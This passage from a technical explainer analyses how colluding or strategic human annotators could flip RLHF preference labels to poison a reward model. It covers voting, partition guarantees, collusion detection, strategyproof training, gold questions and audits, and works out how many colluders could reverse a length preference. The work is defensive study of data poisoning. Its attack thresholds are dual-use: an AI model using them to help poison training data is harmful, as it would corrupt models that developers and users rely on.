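The shift grows because a majority vote increases the lead of whichever side is ahead, and the colluders have changed which side is ahead. Voting doesn't change the share of colluders needed to do this. With $h = 40\%$, $p$ passes one half when $c$ passes one sixth, however many labels each pair has. In the length example, where honest annotators choose the shorter response 40% of the time, this takes four of the 20 annotators. A developer who trains on all three labels instead of the majority answer keeps the shift at 12 points.

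The table assumes that honest annotators split 40–60 on each pair. If they instead agree on every pair, and favour the colluders' side in 40% of the pairs, that side wins 46.2% of pairs under three-way voting and still wins 52% under single labels. Voting therefore protects against colluders much better when honest annotators agree than when their choices are a matter of taste.

Random assignment is essential here. If colluders could choose their pairs, they would put two people on each pair they targeted. With three labels per pair, 20% of the annotators could then decide 30% of the pairs, more than the 20% they would decide with single labels.

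Some developers give more weight to annotators who have agreed with past majorities. In the simulations in *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021), this raised the accuracy of the combined answers from 71% to 78%. Some of the simulated workers usually answer wrongly, but all of them err independently. Collusion can defeat this weighting. In the 40% case above, colluders agree with the three-way majority on 77.0% of their pairs, while honest annotators agree on 74.6%, so the colluders would get slightly more weight.

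### Giving each annotator one vote

Partition voting trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data. If the developer puts all of an annotator's labels into the same part, a dishonest annotator can change at most one model. The guarantee for the earlier vote of 75 to 26 then covers 24 dishonest annotators, rather than only 24 flipped labels, no matter how many labels each annotator supplied.

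In the length example, the developer could train 20 models, each on a different annotator's 50 pairs. Each model has a little under a 90% chance of learning a preference for longer responses, so the vote would be about 18 to 2 and would withstand seven dishonest annotators. Four dishonest annotators can reverse the preference of a single model trained on all the labels. The vote does worse when robustness is measured in flips, because it is guaranteed to withstand only seven, while the single model withstands 59.

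The guarantee depends on keeping annotators' labels apart until the vote. If the developer first takes a majority answer for each pair and then splits the pairs, one annotator can influence many parts. The same pair can appear in several parts, as long as each part uses only the labels of its own annotators. One annotator's answers also must not determine which pairs another annotator sees.

Fifty pairs are enough to learn the sign of one weight but not to train a useful reward model. Putting several annotators in each part gives every model more data but leaves fewer parts, and one dishonest annotator can still corrupt a whole part.

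Dawson and Polikar partly work around the shortage of data. They assume that each item has one label and that the developer knows who supplied it. They first train a model of each labeler on that person's labeled items and everyone else's items with the labels removed. Each model then predicts how its labeler would have labeled the remaining items, so every item has one real or predicted label per labeler. They combine these labels with a crowdsourcing algorithm and train a final classifier on the result, using a method that tolerates noise.

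Dawson and Polikar tested this on images of digits with ten simulated labelers and on images of house numbers with five. Honest labelers made errors on about 7.6% of the digits and about 9% of the house numbers, and dishonest ones gave their second-best guess. They report that their method remained robust, while existing noise-tolerant methods that don't use the source of each label failed under attack. Each labeler model depends on one person's labels, so combining the models by a plain majority vote would extend the partition guarantee to every combined label. The method requires all labelers to receive similar items. It would also have difficulty distinguishing a dishonest annotator from an honest one with unusual tastes, a problem that doesn't arise with digit images.

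### Finding colluders from their agreement

When annotators label the same pairs, their patterns of agreement contain information about who is reliable. The standard framework is the *Dawid-Skene model*, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each annotator has a fixed *confusion matrix*, the table of probabilities

$$h_{k,c} = P(\text{annotator answers } k \mid \text{true label is } c).$$

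It also assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known. An iterative algorithm then estimates the confusion matrices and the true labels together.

For preference pairs, the simplest version gives each annotator one accuracy $a$ and weights their vote by $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and outvotes five who are right 60% of the time, whose weights add up to about 2.0. An annotator who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.2, which reverses their votes. Once the algorithm has estimated that accuracy, their labels are as informative as those of the annotator who is right 90% of the time. Colluders are harder to deal with because their answers are not independent.

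Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for colluders in the table of agreement rates between annotators. With $K$ possible labels, their model describes each honest annotator by a vector of $K^2$ numbers, and the agreement rate of two honest annotators is the dot product of their vectors. The table for honest annotators therefore has rank at most $K^2$, however many annotators it covers. Colluders can agree with each other at rates that don't fit this low-rank structure. The method separates the low-rank part of the table from the exceptions, uses the result to group the annotators, and then identifies the honest group.

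It needs several conditions:

- Honest annotators follow the Dawid-Skene model and do better than chance.
- More than $K^2$ of them have distinct confusion matrices, which means at least five for two-way labels.
- The adversaries see the items but not the honest annotators' answers.
- The developer knows one trustworthy annotator or can assume that most are honest.

With one trusted annotator, the theory allows up to 15 dishonest annotators out of 20. The limit is nine under the alternative assumption that most annotators are honest. Traganitis and Giannakis keep the suspects' labels but merge them into the answers of a single annotator, which greatly reduces the group's influence.

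The amount of overlap between annotators limits what such a method can detect. If 20 annotators supply three labels for each of 1,000 pairs, any two of them share about 16 pairs. Two honest annotators with 80% accuracy agree on 68% of shared pairs on average, and two colluders who coordinate every answer agree on all of them. Perfect agreement on 16 pairs happens by chance about 0.2% of the time, but there are 190 possible pairings of annotators, so one perfect match is weak evidence of collusion, while perfect matches among the same four people would be strong evidence. If colluders coordinated on only 5% of their pairs, their agreement would rise from 68% to 69.6%, and detecting that difference at two standard errors for one pairing would take about 3,400 shared pairs.

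Preference data also violates the model's assumptions even when annotators are honest. A pair on which people reasonably split 60–40 does not have the true label that the model requires. Annotators who all like long answers make correlated errors, and the method may group them as colluders. If most annotators share this habit, a developer who assumes an honest majority would suspect the careful minority.

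### A few trusted labels against a dishonest majority

*Semi-verified learning* gives the developer a small number of labels from a source that is always right. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, prove that this can be enough even when most workers collude. In their model, a share $\alpha$ of the workers is honest and makes an error on any given item with probability at most $\eta$. The rest can answer however they like. If

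$$\eta < \frac{\alpha}{16},$$

an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate classifier, and the number of trusted labels it needs depends on $\alpha$ but not on the size of the dataset.

The algorithm relies on a limit to how many workers can agree on a wrong answer. At most, these are all the dishonest workers plus the honest workers who made an error, a share $1 - (1-\eta)\alpha$ of the pool. With 20% honest workers and a 1% error rate, the limit is 80.2%, and any answer with more support must be right. When support is lower, the algorithm can request a trusted label and drop the workers who got the item wrong. Each such test removes either a wrong majority or a wrong minority of at least 19.8%, but only about 1% of the honest workers. After at most five tests in a large pool, honest workers outnumber dishonest ones. Colluders can avoid removal only by answering correctly, which is equally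 good for the developer.

The theorem requires honest workers to have an error rate below 1.25% when they make up 20% of all workers, and below 5% even when they make up 80%. Honest annotators disagree far more often than that on ordinary preference pairs, so the theorem applies at most to clear-cut judgements, such as whether an answer contains a specific factual error. Zeng and Shen also cover questions that ask which of two items ranks higher, but they again assume one correct ordering and the same low error rates.

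### Annotators who want the model to agree with them

An annotator may reverse labels to make the model suit them rather than to damage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using the economic theory of incentives. Each of $k$ annotators has a reward function that is linear in known features and wants the trained policy to score well on it. The developer wants to maximise the average of these rewards, called social welfare. A training method is *strategyproof* if honest labelling is each annotator's best choice whatever the others do.

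Labelers in this model choose a false reward function and label according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities it implies, rather than selecting individual labels to flip. The definition considers one labeler at a time, so it doesn't cover groups that coordinate.

A small example shows how a labeler can gain by labeling dishonestly. Response $a$ has features $(0.5, 0.5)$ and response $b$ has $(0.75, 0)$. One labeler cares only about the first feature, with weights $(1, 0)$, and the other only about the second, with weights $(0, 1)$. A method that adds up their fitted rewards selects $a$, with a total of 1 against 0.75 for $b$, and the first labeler receives a reward of 0.5. If the first labeler instead labels as though they disliked the second feature, with weights $(1, -1)$, the method selects $b$ and they receive 0.75. In direct comparisons of the two responses, the dishonest labels favour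 $b$ 68% of the time, up from 56% for honest labels, so the labeler has to change only about one label in eight.

In the worst case, one strategic labeler can destroy nearly all of the welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which fits each labeler's reward separately and then maximises a cautious estimate of the average. In their construction, all labelers but one weakly prefer response $a$. The remaining labeler slightly prefers $b$ and claims to care strongly about a feature of $b$ that matters to nobody. This claim outweighs all the honest preferences, so the method selects $b$.

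The construction needs the honest labelers' preferences to become weaker as the number of labelers grows. With 20 labelers, 19 might favour $a$ by a reward margin of 0.1, which means choosing it 52.5% of the time. The strategic labeler must then report a margin of just over 1.9 in favour of $b$, which means choosing it about 87% of the time. If the developer instead pooled all the labels, $a$ would still win 50.5% of them. The strategic labeler could tip the pooled result only by choosing $b$ almost every time, and only because the others were nearly indifferent. The theorem shows that no general limit on the damage exists for such a method, but it does not show that one annotator in 20 can usually take over a model.

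### The price of removing the incentive

Preventing all strategic labeling can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ labelers, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 5% with 20 labelers. More data doesn't raise this limit, because it comes from incentives rather than estimation.

The proof treats each possible response as a candidate in an election. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners must follow one fixed voter. Suppose each of $k$ labelers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all of them value the same second choice at almost 1. Choosing that shared second choice gives an average welfare of nearly 1, while following one labeler gives $1/k$. A related theorem extends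 the argument to methods that choose at random.

Other researchers have proposed payments that reward honest labelling. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical and instead restrict the kinds of problems their method has to handle. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate):

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry reward to each labeler's data separately.
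2. Around each fitted weight vector, form the set of weights that the labels cannot confidently rule out.
3. Take one weight vector from each set and compute the median for each feature. Repeat for every possible combination to get a set of medians.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable median in that set.

The median removes the benefit of exaggeration. Suppose three labelers have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2 on length. The average is 0.3 and the median is 0.5. If the third labeler reports −2, the average drops to −0.3, but the median stays at 0.5. The false claim about an irrelevant feature also has no effect on the median, because the other labelers all give that feature a weight of zero.

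For this to remove the incentive completely, labelers must be able to treat each feature as a separate decision. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the average feature values available to the policy form a hyperrectangle (a rectangle in many dimensions), so the policy can raise or lower any feature without changing the range available for the others. A language model can't do this if the features are length and amount of detail, because very short answers can't contain much detail. The example with responses $a$ and $b$ doesn't satisfy this assumption either.

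Even under this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof because it has to estimate weights from noisy labels. With $d$ features and $n$ labels per labeler, a labeler's possible gain from dishonesty is at most of order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_i$ measures how well that labeler's pairs cover all the policies the method might choose. With 4,096 features and 50 labels each, the square root alone is about 9, so the bound says nothing useful for rewards on an ordinary scale. With ten features and 1,000 labels each, it is 0.1.

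The bound on lost welfare is even harder to make small. Leaving out logarithms and constants, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \times \text{coverage},$$

where the coverage term now concerns only the best policy. More labelers reduce the first part but increase the second. For 20 labelers and ten features, getting the second part down to 0.1 takes 400,000 labels from each labeler if the coverage term and the constant are both 1.

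The first part also depends on the assumption, unstated in the published proof, that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean as the number of labelers grows. This is true for symmetric distributions but not in general. If 60% of labelers have a weight of 0.1 on length and 40% have a weight of −1, the mean is −0.34 and the median is 0.1. Short answers then give the highest average welfare, but using the median leads to long ones however many labelers take part. In such cases the method puts the majority's mild preference ahead of the minority's much stronger one.

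### What pooled training already does

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels without fitting a reward for each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting model has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery randomly picks one of the people who labeled it, in proportion to how many labels they supplied, and follows that person's choice. Influence therefore grows with workload, and someone who supplied 25% of the labels on a topic has 25% of the influence there.

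Under this lottery, labelers who always mark the response they prefer, however weakly, gain nothing by lying, but those who follow Bradley-Terry probabilities gain by exaggerating. Suppose an annotator supplied 5% of the labels on some kind of comparison and would honestly mark the longer response 60% of the time. By marking it every time, this annotator can raise the model's rate of choosing it by two percentage points. If the annotator supplied 50 of those labels, that takes about 20 flips.

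The result assumes fixed features, the same mix of questions in training and use, and a model that chooses between responses according to the fitted probabilities. If a developer instead optimises strongly for the highest reward, the model's choice becomes closer to a winner-takes-all vote, where a small change in the labels can switch the outcome.

A lottery among labelers can also lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people have a strong preference and most have a weak opposite one. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this worst case in any of four datasets of human choices, including 2,387 annotators' preferences between language model responses. The strategyproof lottery lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in these datasets. But it left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random, as did pooled RLHF and the policy with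 the highest average welfare.

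## What gold questions, agreement checks and removal add

The estimate that four or five dishonest annotators could reverse the length preference assumes that nobody checks their work, though developers who pay for preference labels usually do. Checks can reduce the number of labels one person reverses, but they work much better on pairs with a clear answer than on pairs that are hard to judge. Removing annotators or pairs can also change what the model learns.

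### How developers manage annotators

A developer typically gives applicants a screening test, then uses written guidelines to train those who pass. During labelling, the developer mixes in *gold questions*, pairs with an agreed answer, to measure each annotator's accuracy. The developer also gives some ordinary pairs to several annotators to measure how often they agree, and an expert may audit a sample of finished labels. Annotators who do badly get more training or lose access to the project. Removing them helps only if the developer also discards their existing labels or sends those pairs to someone else. *Users as Annotators* (2025) divides these activities into estimating quality and improving it, and notes that preferences often have no true answer to check against.

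*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. All of them went through training and took attention tests. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and people audited the explanations. Such an audit can catch someone who hasn't read the responses. But a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the recorded label is right, because most participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment didn't notice that the explanation page had swapped their choice.

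OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the screening test, in which applicants ranked responses and flagged sensitive text. OpenAI compared their answers with its researchers' and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. The selected annotators later agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, less often than a separate group that had not taken the test (77.3%).

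Anthropic chose not to filter annotators by agreement when it collected the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers expected people who wrote well and held interesting conversations to judge responses well too, so they spot-checked the writing instead. They hoped a large, diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. When they later measured how often crowdworkers' choices matched their own, the rate was only about 63%, which they called poor.

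Anthropic's researchers looked mainly at their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data. Having so few people supply most of the labels matters more for robustness than the choice of test. To reverse a preference as strong as in the length example, annotators who always mark the shorter response must supply just over a sixth of the labels. If 20 people each supply 4%, five of them are enough. In a dataset the size of Community Alignment, with the work spread evenly, it would take about 600 people.

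The labelling format also affects how many labels one decision can change. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and each ranking produced a label for every possible pair. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so reversing it flips 36 labels.

### A test with 20 gold questions

Suppose a developer gives each annotator 20 gold questions and removes anyone who gets fewer than 16 right. If the annotator answers each question correctly with probability $a$, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

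$$\sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k} a^k (1-a)^{20-k}.$$

An annotator with 90% accuracy passes 95.7% of the time. If the same person reverses 30% of their labels at random, their accuracy falls to $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$, where the second term counts the mistakes that reversal corrects. They then pass only 13.7% of the time.

The last column of the table uses the length example, with 20 annotators who each label 50 pairs. It gives the number of annotators needed to make the weight negative if each flips the stated share of their labels, all on large-difference pairs in which the longer response won.

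| Share of labels reversed | Accuracy on gold questions | Chance of passing | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95.7% | – |
| 10% | 82% | 71.5% | 13 |
| 20% | 74% | 37.5% | 7 |
| 30% | 66% | 13.7% | 5 |

If checks actually limit each annotator to 10% reversed labels, each can flip at most five labels. Twelve annotators who each flip five would bring the slope to zero, and a thirteenth would make it negative. Reversing the preference therefore takes 13 of the 20 annotators, compared with five without the checks.

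A test this short can't enforce a 10% limit, because 71.5% of annotators at that limit pass it. Raising the pass mark to 18 lowers that share to 27%, but it also removes about a third of the honest annotators who are 90% accurate. Telling 82% accuracy from 90%, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 200 gold questions. That is four times the workload of an annotator in the example, and about three times the median of 67 comparisons per person in Community Alignment. Someone who labels several thousand pairs can answer 200 gold questions with little extra work, so the questions are most informative about prolific annotators, who could also do the most damage.

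Every figure in the table assumes that an annotator's behaviour on gold questions represents their behaviour on the other pairs. This assumption can fail even when annotators are honest, because gold questions need a clear answer, while many ordinary pairs are close calls on which people may tire or guess more often. In the length example, annotators split 60–40 on every kind of pair, so no pair would qualify as a gold question. A high score on gold questions would then come from a different kind of comparison, and the 10% limit would be an assumption about the labels that determine the length preference.

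### Choosing the questions and paying for results

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions that have near-certain answers and look like the ordinary ones. To find candidates, they run an existing reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Experts can then check the selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by this measure.

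The study compared gold questions with ordinary attention checks, which tell the reader which option to select. Ninety people on the research platform Prolific each saw nine pairs of responses and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were checks. Half of the participants got these two as gold questions, and the other half got the same pairs with an added instruction saying which response to select. Anyone who got both checks right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

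| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs, both checks right | Accuracy on other pairs, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed answers | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap is 11.1 points for gold questions and 7.0 for instructed answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions are better at separating good annotators from poor ones. That is plausible, but the 4-point difference between the gaps could be chance, because with 45 people per group and seven other pairs each, its standard error is at least 5 points. The seven other pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show that gold questions predict accuracy on close calls.

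Their theory assumes that annotators weigh the bonus against the effort of earning it. If effort were fixed at a level that kept accuracy above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions. But a longer test is also more predictable, so annotators can reduce their effort until their accuracy is closer to the pass mark and still expect the bonus. Bad luck therefore still affects who gets it. With a long test and a pass mark of 80%, a developer should expect accuracy of a little over 80%, even from people who could reach 90%. For them, a drop to 80% is equivalent to flipping 12.5% of labels at random.

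*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises in proportion to the score. The developer loses some value under either contract because it cannot observe effort directly. With $n$ checked labels, this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the bonus and $1/n$ under proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the loss to about 44% of its original size under the bonus and to 25% under proportional pay. No contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate than proportional pay.

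Both papers model annotators who answer some questions at random to save effort. Neither analyses annotators who want to change the model. Such an annotator has a reason to reverse labels, and the payment offsets that reason only if the bonus is worth more to them than the change.

The gold-question paper's evidence of cheating fits the effort-saving model. It comes from a Reddit post by someone who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the labelling platform Outlier and complained that people "tried to cheat and scam the system". Anthropic also reported banning a small number of workers for very low-quality data. Neither account gives a rate or describes anyone reversing labels to influence a model. People who cheat for money want to finish quickly, so they guess or follow simple habits such as always picking the first response. If the responses are shown in random order, both behaviours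 resemble random flips.

### Expert audits and repeated questions

The paper on monitoring also calculates how many labels an expert must inspect. In its model, an annotator considers each pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. An $\eta$ of 80% is equivalent to flipping 10% of labels at random, because half of the coin tosses match the careful answer.

Liu and colleagues derive a lower limit on the error of any audit that tries to tell fully careful annotators from less careful ones. For pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, an auditor needs roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reduce the error to a reasonable level. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the auditor knows the true preference probability for every pair. They point out that if annotators each produce 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to inspect a few hundred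 per person. An auditor needs far fewer labels for the preference dataset from Skywork, a developer of reward models, because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

A practical audit counts how often the annotator and the expert agree. Let $p$ be the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response and $p_e$ the same probability for the expert. The expected agreement rate is

$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{the average of } 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac12\right).$$

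In the length example, a perfectly careful annotator and the expert each choose the longer response 60% of the time, so $\bar{c}$ is 0.04. The careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and a coin-tosser agrees 50% of the time. Telling the two annotators apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way takes about 6,800 audited pairs. If the expert always gave the majority's answer, it would take about 270, which is still more than the 50 pairs each annotator labels.

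Liu and colleagues propose giving annotators some of the same pairs twice. If a careful annotator contradicts themselves with probability $\delta/2$, the expected rate of consistent answers is

$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

Showing annotators the same pair twice tests their consistency, whether or not other people share their taste. With $\delta = 0.2$, careful annotators repeat their answer 90% of the time and those who answer at random repeat it 50% of the time, so about 13 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close calls, this method had a lower error than any expert audit could achieve over a wide range of sample sizes.

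Repeating comparisons measures how careful annotators are but is little help in identifying their motives. Someone who always picks the shorter response is perfectly consistent, whether they like short answers or want to change the model.

### When disagreement is not error

If a developer used majority answers as gold answers in the length example, an honest annotator would match them 60% of the time and pass the 20-question test only 5% of the time. Someone who always picked the longer response would always pass. The test would remove almost everyone except people who choose by length, a habit that a careful developer might want to correct.

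Real agreement rates are not much higher. Anthropic's crowdworkers matched researchers' choices 63% of the time on average. An annotator with that rate would pass about 9% of the time if ordinary comparisons served as gold questions. Strict filtering would have removed most of those workers, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show how many disagreements were mistakes.

Whether disagreement counts as error depends on why the developer asked people at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles:

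- Annotators may extend the developer's own judgement to new cases. Gold answers written by the developer are then the right standard.
- They may supply evidence. Agreement is a sensible check if the evidence concerns a fact, but less so if the aim is to find out what a population thinks.
- They may have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Removing people for disagreeing would then defeat the purpose.

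Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing checks for each. Splitting alone can reduce disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement under the single question presumably came from people weighing the two qualities differently.

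Removing disputed pairs instead of annotators can exaggerate a preference in the data. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a dataset from which the researchers removed 15% of samples because annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on the better output. In the length example, if three honest annotators label each pair and the developer applies a strict version of this rule, keeping only unanimous results, the longer response wins unanimously with probability $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$ and the shorter one with probability $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$. The developer keeps 28% of the pairs, and the longer response wins 77% of those. The fitted weight on length triples, from 0.47 to about 1.4, although nobody made a mistake. Any single annotator can also remove a pair by dissenting.

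### What filtering inconsistent annotators changes

Removing people for inconsistency seems safer than removing them for disagreement, because each person is compared only with themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how removing inconsistent people changes the results. They used two public datasets in which people scored responses from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between them, and looked for cases where the same person had scored identical or very similar items.

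Large contradictions were common. In the PRISM dataset, one person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of ratings on equivalent pairs of requests differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves, and that demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a screening questionnaire would not have found these people in advance.

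The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

It is not clear that filtering makes the verdicts better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it improves the resulting reward model. The link between consistency and severity may come partly from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Removing inconsistent people would then remove the more lenient ones, including some with considered views. Either way, a routine quality rule changed a large share of verdicts and tended to push them towards "harmful". Someone estimating how far flipped labels could move a model should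 also retrain with and without the developer's own filters, since the filters may move it further.

### Errors that annotators share

Good instructions and tools reduce individual mistakes, but they can also cause many annotators to make the same mistake. Suppose three annotators each have a 10% error rate. If their errors are independent, any two agree 82% of the time and the majority is wrong on 2.8% of pairs. If half of each person's errors instead come from a shared source, such as a misleading guideline or a search result they all read, agreement between any two rises to about 91%, but the majority is wrong on 5.8% of pairs, about twice as many as before.

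During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. On any pair where these qualities conflict, this change could reverse the label of every annotator who follows instructions. Gold questions can't reveal a mistake in a guideline if the same guideline determines the gold answers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites a related finding by Parmar and colleagues that a dataset creator's instructions can bias annotators and lead to overestimates of a model's performance.

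Annotators increasingly have language models to help them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested three ways of labelling. Adding a language model's notes on the type of task and what to look for raised the reward model's score by 1.1 points. The full procedure, which also gave annotators search engines and leading language models, raised it by 3.2 points. The tools therefore seem to help on average, but the comparison did not test whether the annotators' remaining errors fell on the same pairs. Annotators who consult a language model without saying so could also make errors overlap, and the developer would be less likely to look for it.

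A developer can test for shared errors by having a second group label a sample of pairs without the tools or with independently written guidelines. If labelers disagree much more between the two groups than within them, the errors or standards within a group have a common source.

### Which assumptions the checks support

Gold questions and audits give the most support to the assumption that labels are accurate on average. If 20 annotators answer 20 gold questions each and get 40 of the 400 wrong, the error rate on clear pairs is about 10%, give or take 3 points. That is a reasonable starting value for the flip rate in a robust DPO loss, though the rate may be higher on pairs that are harder to judge.

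The same 40 errors are also evidence of whether mistakes tend to favour one kind of response, which a pass mark ignores. If the longer response is correct in half of the gold questions and errors don't depend on length, about 20 of the errors should favour the longer response, with a standard deviation of about 3. A split of 30 to 10 would be strong evidence that errors depend on length. The same comparison works for any feature the developer thinks of testing, and pooling all annotators makes up for the small number of questions each one answers.

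These checks give less support to the assumption that annotators make errors independently. Giving several annotators the same items can expose a few who agree suspiciously often, but high agreement across the whole workforce may reflect either accuracy or a shared mistake.

Setting an upper limit on chosen flips, the $K$ in the certificates, requires an assumption about how many annotators would collude as well as a limit on each one's flips. In the length example, limiting each of the 20 annotators to 10% reversed labels still permits 100 flips, well above the 61 that reverse the weight. To keep the weight from turning negative even if all 20 collude, the developer would have to limit each annotator to three flips in 50 labels, fewer than the five mistakes expected from an honest annotator with 90% accuracy. If the developer can enforce the 10% limit, the length preference is safe as long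 as no more than 11 annotators collude. Gold questions can help enforce that limit, but they provide no evidence about how many annotators would collude.
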